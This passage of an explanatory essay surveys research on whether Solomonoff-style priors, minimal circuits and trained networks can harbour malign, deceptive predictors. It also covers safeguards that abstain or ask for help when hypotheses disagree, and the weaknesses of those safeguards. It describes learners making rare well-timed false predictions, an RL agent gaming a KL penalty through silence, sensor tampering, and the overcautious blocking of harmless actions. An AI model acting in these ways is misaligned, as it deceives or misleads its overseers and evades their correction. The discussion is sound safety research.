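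A stricter rule would discard slow programs altogether. In the 2025 discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, the commenter who defended error bounds favoured this approach, called *time-limited induction*, which also caps the length of programs. The choice of machine again has only a limited effect. The commenter found time-limited induction easier to reason about because everything in it is finite and computable.

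The critic replied that a time limit would usually rule out our own universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation to run. Under the speed prior, a program that takes 2^400 steps loses 400 bits and could still outweigh its rivals if they were long enough. With a limit of 2^60 steps, it has no weight, however well it fits the data. With the intended hypothesis excluded, the remaining programs won't correspond to what people mean by a scientific hypothesis, and the critic thought the predictor would work only because it had searched a huge space of programs. That search could plausibly find another, more efficient learning program with a better prior.

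The defender was happy with that because they only wanted a computable predictor that works well. They argued that scientists don't simulate the universe either, and that most science outside particle physics consists of finding better approximations. The critic answered that people judge a theory by its own complexity, not that of the approximations they use to apply it. Newton's law of gravity doesn't become less believable because a program for predicting tides is long, but a time-limited predictor has to judge the tide program directly.

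They also disagreed about whether a learning program would rank highest. The defender argued that the shortest way to write a predictor is almost never a general learner that finds and runs it. The critic thought that even a moderately complex world could easily take more bits to describe than many kinds of learner.

Suppose the best direct predictor takes 10,000 bits and a learner takes 500. The learner starts with 2^9,500 times as much weight, but it has to learn from the data what the direct predictor already contains, and it loses weight through its mistakes. If it loses fewer than 9,500 bits, it stays ahead. This is possible only if the learner has an unusually compact way of encoding predictors, and we could then use the same encoding to shorten the direct predictor. Including the decoder, the shortened version would take roughly as many bits as the learner's length plus the bits it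 loses.

By this count the learner gains no large lasting advantage, but it isn't eliminated, and it can hold most of the weight while there is still a lot to learn. If it has goals of its own, the error bound still allows it to make rare, well-timed false predictions.

One commenter in the same discussion accepted that an agent built from time-limited induction and causal decision theory would have problems, but asked how serious they would be after simple patches, such as encrypting the agent's thoughts and giving it pain sensors. The commenter wouldn't have trusted such an agent with the future of the universe, but didn't expect it to fail any time soon.

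### Can the smallest circuit be malign?

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops, each of which does one operation. A program can repeat ten lines of code a trillion times, but a circuit needs new gates for each repetition. Choosing the smallest circuit therefore penalises computation much more harshly than a logarithmic penalty does.

In a 2018 post, *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain what he called a daemon, an agent with its own goals that predicts well because it benefits from doing so and may stop predicting well when circumstances change. He was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, and his intuition was that "too much compute" was to blame. He suspected that they wouldn't appear in a predictor chosen only for its efficiency.

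Suppose a circuit has a million gates, and 50,000 of them work out whether predicting well still serves the agent's goals. On every input that the task covers, the answer is yes. Replacing those 50,000 gates with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit that solves the task equally well, so the original wasn't the smallest one. The smaller circuit could also never switch to bad predictions on the basis of the agent's goals.

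This is hard to turn into a proof, partly because terms like "daemon" lack exact definitions. Another obstacle, which Christiano points out, is that the parts of a computation can be tangled together. The agent might even be scrambled cryptographically, and then no efficient procedure could turn the circuit into a smaller one that still works. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof couldn't rely on an efficient method for building it.

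Hubinger (2019) argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit can be malign if the task involves learning. Suppose there are a million image-sorting problems, each with its own labelled examples. A circuit with a separate 1,000-gate solution for each problem needs a billion gates. A circuit that searches for a rule that fits the examples and then applies it might need only ten million, in which case the smallest circuit for the whole set would be one that learns.

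The fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest rule. The circuit has no unnecessary gates, but the rule it finds may still use unnecessary computation. The circuit might search for simple rules because they are easy to find, and the universal prior gives weight to malign agents because it favours simplicity. If the circuit finds a malign rule for even one of the million problems, its output on that problem is malign too.

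Hubinger combines a set of problems into a single task, which picks one of them at random at the start and stays with it. A circuit's expected score on this task equals its average score on the set, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given score is the same for both. If that circuit gives a malign output on one of the problems, the smallest circuit for this single task can behave malignly.

A commenter pointed out that this proof uses no facts about deception or search. It would work equally well for any other property of a circuit, and it shows that the question about sets of problems is equivalent to the question about single tasks. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be made much more general, and said the description of learning was meant to make its assumptions plausible. The argument therefore depends on whether the smallest circuit for some natural set of problems is a learner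 that sometimes finds a malign rule.

Another commenter doubted this. People use machine learning because they can't write down a direct solution to problems like recognising images, but the smallest circuit isn't limited to what people can write, so it could leave out the search and contain only the result. Hubinger replied that storing results makes the circuit too large once there are enough problems. For example, repeatedly stepping downhill is hard to beat as a way to find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter accepted that a giant table of answers would do worse when the possible inputs are unlimited, but still expected the best solution to consist of very good shortcuts instead of a general search.

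Some learning may be unavoidable in the sealed room case, because a person who thinks about a problem for a year learns things along the way, and a circuit that predicts the report may have to learn them too. Hubinger suggests that a measure that also rewarded the circuit for searching only among small circuits might make the argument fail, but doesn't know what that measure would be. Hubinger thinks penalising computation could still be part of a solution, but can't be all of it.

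### What carries over to trained networks

Christiano didn't think his question about circuits was very important in itself, because nearly all realistic ways of training a predictor strongly favour simple solutions. His example is *weight sharing*, where a neural network uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in many places. A convolutional network, for instance, applies one small set of weights at every position in an image.

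Taylor observes that sufficiently large convolutional networks have the same problem as Solomonoff induction, because they can simulate systems like the Game of Life. A cell's next state in that game depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours, so a few dozen weights are enough to calculate it. If the calculation takes 50 weights, the number needed to run a grid of a million cells for 1,000 ticks depends almost entirely on how much the network reuses them across cells and ticks.

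| Where the network reuses its weights | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50 billion |
| At every position, but not at every tick | 50,000 |
| At every position and every tick | 50 |

With full sharing, a larger grid and a longer history need no extra weights, much as a program in the universal prior can run for more steps without being longer. Without sharing, every step of computation needs its own weights, and training has to set all of them correctly. Taylor calls this a severe penalty on additional computation, and reports Christiano's view that networks without weight sharing are probably benign. But these networks closely resemble circuits, so Hubinger's argument is a reason to doubt this view too. A network without weight sharing could still contain a learner if that was the way to do its task with the fewest weights.

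Few important networks are of this kind. Large language models apply the same weights at every position in a text, and a model that writes out its reasoning applies them again for each new piece of text it produces. Such a model can therefore do more computation without more weights.

A network that could in principle simulate an alien civilisation may have no tendency to do so. The universal prior gives some probability to every program from the start. Training usually begins with random parameters and changes them in small steps that reduce the network's errors, so it may never reach parameters that would predict very well, whether malign or not. Simulating a world until life evolved, spread and learned to imitate our data would also take vastly more computation than any real network uses. Hubinger cautions that the argument about simple programs being deceptive doesn't straightforwardly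 apply to real machine learning systems.

Hubinger's learner inside a learner and Taylor's abstract reasoner are easier to imagine in a real network because neither has to simulate a world. Hubinger quotes Ortega and colleagues, who wrote in 2018 that a system of limited capacity can start learning how to learn without anyone intending it, and that designers can't easily control what it learns this way.

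Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, but this guess is about ideal Solomonoff induction and doesn't settle what trained networks will do. Wyeth points out that a robot built to use Solomonoff induction would have to rely on some approximation, "which the malign prior argument may or may not apply to", and isn't sure whether the question is purely academic. A network could also acquire its own goals during training for reasons unrelated to aliens or short programs, and a proof that the universal prior is benign wouldn't rule that out.

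## Declining to predict when the leading hypotheses disagree

A malign hypothesis does harm only when it predicts something different from the intended one. If a system consulted both, their predictions would conflict when the agents tried to deceive people, and the system could stop and ask a person for the right answer. Nobody would have to correct the prior or work out which hypothesis was malign. But the system has to keep consulting the intended hypothesis, however low its posterior weight is compared with the malign one's.

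### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

A commenter under Taylor's post compared one of the proposed repairs with KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner that must, for each input, either predict the output accurately or answer "I don't know". An adversary may choose the inputs, and the learner observes the output after each "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and failures must be rare. The learner may also answer "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

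The simplest method starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. The learner makes a prediction only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it answers "I don't know", observes the output and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong. This deletes at least one hypothesis each time, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses answers "I don't know" at most N − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 379 times and never makes a wrong prediction.

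A learner that refuses to guess can abstain far more often than a guessing learner would make mistakes. Suppose an output is "true" only when every condition in some unknown subset of 40 conditions holds. A learner that guesses "false" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" about a million times. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) relates KWIK to a setting in which a mistake carries infinite loss and an abstention carries finite loss. This setting fits the sealed-room case reasonably well if acting on a planted report would be a catastrophe.

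The method doesn't work when applied directly to the universal prior, because infinitely many hypotheses fit any data and some of them always disagree about the next bit. The system has to ignore hypotheses below some weight, and its safety depends on that threshold.

### An imitator that asks for help

Michael Cohen, who disputed the bit counts with Christiano, had also worked on a system of this kind. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that learns to act like a person, called the demonstrator. An action could be anything from turning a steering wheel to writing the next letter of a report. At each step, the imitator does the following:

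1. It ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by their current weight.
2. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, and a smaller α keeps more hypotheses.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. If the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.
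5. If the demonstrator chose, it updates the weights. It learns nothing from its own actions.

Suppose four hypotheses have 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% of the weight, and α is 0.05. The imitator keeps the first three. If they give action A probabilities of 90%, 80% and 30%, and action B the rest, the imitator takes A 30% of the time, takes B 10% of the time, and asks the other 60%. Raising α to 0.1 would remove the third hypothesis, because its 9% is less than a tenth of the first three hypotheses' combined 99%. The imitator would then ask only 10% of the time.

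The guarantees assume that the true hypothesis about the demonstrator has a prior weight w greater than zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator keeps the true hypothesis at every step. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes this probability at least 99%. As long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, its probability of choosing any given action by itself is never higher than the demonstrator's, so it never chooses an action that the demonstrator would never take.

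Write q for the probability of asking at a given step, and A for the number of possible actions. The theorem about questions is

expected sum of q³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

If the hypotheses are deterministic, q is always 0 or 1, and the theorem limits the number of questions. Otherwise the imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. For example, if q at step t were 1/√t, the sum of its cubes would stay below 3, but the imitator would ask roughly 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

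Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an invented travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. It asked an average of about 487 questions over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. Clients would quit once the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes, but none did in 20 runs. If the hypotheses started with equal weights, the theorem's upper bound would be about 2 × 10^50 questions, so the bound can be far higher than the number actually asked.

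### Ten bits behind, then sixty

To see how malign hypotheses affect this approach, suppose that by the time people ask for the report, only deterministic hypotheses that fit the whole record remain. Together, the malign ones outweigh the true one by 10 bits, or 1,024 to 1. The true hypothesis then has a weight of 1/1,025, which we can use as w by treating the current weights as a new prior. The second column shows the same calculation for a gap of 60 bits.

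| | 10 bits behind | 60 bits behind |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the intended hypothesis (w) | 1/1,025 | 9 × 10^−19 |
| α that gives 99% assurance | 10^−5 | 9 × 10^−21 |
| Questions the theorem allows, with two possible actions | 5 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^79 |
| Questions if every malign hypothesis weighs as much as the intended one and the learner deletes one at a time | 1,024 | 10^18 |

Fifty extra bits multiply the theorem's limit by about 2^200, because α has to shrink with w and the limit depends on the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether anyone can improve it. Even the far more favourable count in the last row grows by a factor of 2^50.

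The guarantee about unlikely events is also weaker. The paper proves that an event that would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. With the 10-bit figures and a single choice between two actions, this bound is informative only for events to which the demonstrator gives a probability below about 1 in 10^1,600,000, so it is useful mainly for things the demonstrator would practically never do.

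A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's post about the paper, explained why some of these questions are unavoidable. Suppose there are 1,025 equally weighted hypotheses, one correct and the rest malign, and 1,025 decisions. On one decision, all the malign hypotheses predict the same wrong answer. On each of the others, a different malign hypothesis is the only one that predicts a wrong answer. The hypotheses split 1,024 to 1 on the first decision, whichever kind it is. Each question before the decision on which the malign hypotheses agree removes one of them, so the next split is 1,023 to 1, and so on. The system can't tell from the split whether the majority is right, so it has to keep asking until that decision comes. If it comes last, the system will have asked 1,024 questions.

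When the malign hypotheses all deviate together, one question eliminates them all. The other questions come from earlier false alarms. But if the designers tried to reduce the number of questions by ignoring any hypothesis that disagreed with all the others, the system would ignore the intended hypothesis when the malign ones deviated, find no disagreement, and output the planted answer with complete confidence.

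Cohen replied that the number of questions should grow much more slowly at first. Most hypotheses that start with more weight than the truth would fail to predict even an ordinary paragraph like the one he was writing, so each observation would eliminate a large fraction of them. He agreed that once only hypotheses that can predict well remain, what matters is the weight of the correct model relative to the treacherous ones.

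Another commenter sketched a less demanding rule that uses this. The designers estimate an upper limit ε on the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses and a lower limit δ on the weight of the true one, and discard any hypothesis with weight below δ. For each bit, the system adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. If the two totals differ by more than ε, the malign hypotheses can't have changed which is larger, so the system outputs the bit with the larger total. It also outputs a bit if all the remaining hypotheses predict the same one. Otherwise, it declines to predict and asks for the answer.

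While the total weight is much larger than ε, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, so the number of questions is roughly log2(1/ε) + ε/δ. In the invented example from earlier sections, the agents' program is 240 bits long and the intended one is 250, which gives about 240 + 1,024 questions. If the intended program were 300 bits long, the second term would be about 10^18, and a person answering one question a second would need nearly three times the age of the universe to finish.

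Designers must know ε and δ to apply the rule, so they still have to choose values for the uncertain bit counts. The first commenter thought ε/δ could quite possibly be 2^100 or more. The second proposed shrinking the ratio by giving every hypothesis a large allowance for a complicated output channel, so that malign programs would gain little from having a simple one. The first feared that any mistake in the details would leave a gap for attackers. The second doubted that most such gaps were exploitable, because agents who evolved in universes that a flawed prior favours would tend to share the flaw and aim at similar universes instead of ours.

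### An agent kept close to an imitator

People often want a system to do better than the person it imitates. A common method is to train an agent to earn rewards while penalising it for departing from an imitator's behaviour. The penalty, called KL divergence, measures how much evidence the agent's actions would give that the agent, rather than the imitator, produced them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty may not constrain an advanced agent if the imitator is an ordinary Bayesian mixture.

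Their proof takes each hypothesis about the demonstrator and adds an instruction to switch to maximizing reward after some unprecedented event. If the instruction takes 40 bits, the altered hypothesis keeps 2^(−40) of the original's weight until the event, which would be too little to matter in pure prediction. But a reward-seeking agent can choose to follow the altered hypothesis. Its total penalty is then about 40 bits, however long it continues, even if the real demonstrator would never act that way.

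More training data hardly helps. It only increases the description length of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment, with a limit on its total KL divergence from the original model over each conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Under the tighter of two limits, the agent could adopt behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. GPT-3.5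 rated the original model's transcripts above this agent's in about 85% of comparisons.

The experiment shows an agent finding a simple behaviour that the imitator hadn't ruled out. It doesn't show that maximum-reward behaviour is generally simple, which the theory also requires, and Mixtral is not a Bayesian mixture over all programs.

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the agent's departures from the cautious imitator described above. As long as that imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it gives no action a higher probability than the real demonstrator does, so an action the demonstrator would never take carries an infinite penalty. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator in practice. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several models together might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on them where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover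 all the relevant hypotheses.

### Letting the most pessimistic theory decide

The same idea can screen actions that another system proposes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a system that keeps theories by the same α rule as the imitator and blocks an action if any of them predicts too high a probability of harm. As long as the true theory is among those kept, the highest estimate is at least the true probability of harm. If α is less than a hundredth of the true theory's prior weight, with 99% probability the highest estimate is never below the true probability.

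Bengio and colleagues tested this on a gambling game with ten options, in which an unusually high reward made the machine explode. When α was close to 1, the system rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Setting α close to 0 made it block nearly everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. If a malign hypothesis had far more weight than the intended one, designers would have to move α towards 0.

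The method can also protect against a deviation before it shows up in any data. Suppose one theory predicts when harm has occurred, and another predicts when the sensors will record harm. As long as the sensors work, no data can change their relative odds. With a small enough α, the system is very likely to keep both theories. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the system can block the first attempt to tamper.

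A blocked action is never tested, however, so a theory that wrongly predicts disaster from it loses no weight. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, though this would work only for plans the mentor is willing to try.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, instead proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the expected probability of harm across all plausible interpretations of the data. This avoids arbitrarily choosing between two equally good explanations, but it gives little protection when the correct explanation has much less weight than the others. If the intended hypothesis has 1/1,025 of the weight and predicts harm with certainty, while the malign hypotheses predict none, the expected probability of harm is about 0.1%.

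Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system withholds an answer if it predicts that answering would raise the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. They also argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals if it never rewards predictions for their effects on the world. But they guarantee safety only relative to the Bayesian posterior, the weights that hypotheses have after updating on the data, and acknowledge that a bad prior can make that posterior wrong. If malign hypotheses already hold most of the posterior, a predictor that faithfully reports it could pass on their planted message even if it had no goals of its own.

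### When the answer takes a year

In Taylor's example, only the person in the sealed room could answer the system's question, and that person needs a year. If the system declines to predict the report, people are safe from the planted message, but they have to wait and they lose the benefit they built the predictor for. In the worst case with a 10-bit gap, they might face 1,024 such refusals before eliminating the malign hypotheses.

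Even honest hypotheses could cause a refusal, because a report contains many bits. If the kept hypotheses agree so closely that the imitator has only a 0.1% chance of asking at each bit, its chance of completing a 10,000-bit report without asking is about 1 in 22,000.

People could make the predictions quicker to check by having the system imitate a person who works for an hour and leaves notes for the next hour. When the hypotheses disagreed, a real person would take over for that hour. If this happened in one hour out of a hundred, a year of continuous thought would take about 88 hours of human work. The result would no longer be a prediction of the person in the room, and people would have to trust reasoning that passes through thousands of sets of notes.

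One commenter on Cohen's post considered a related use in HCH, a scheme in which a simulated person can pass parts of a question to other simulated people. The commenter pointed out that with N people, the system might have to limit the relative increase in each person's risk of a catastrophic action to about 1/N, so the number of questions would grow at least in proportion to N.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also show that the rate of asking can safely fall towards zero if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Avoiding catastrophe is a demanding standard because the chances of surviving each decision multiply. A system that avoids catastrophe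 99.9% of the time on each decision has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the total shortfall compared with the mentor, not just the average per decision, to approach zero as the planned number of decisions grows.

Agents who can't deceive such a system may still be able to stop it. Systems with similar priors would keep similar hypotheses, so a disagreement that stopped one could stop all of them at once. A commenter under Cohen's post lists this as an open problem. A person can take over from one system for an hour, but people who depended on many systems might not have enough time or skill to replace them all in an emergency.
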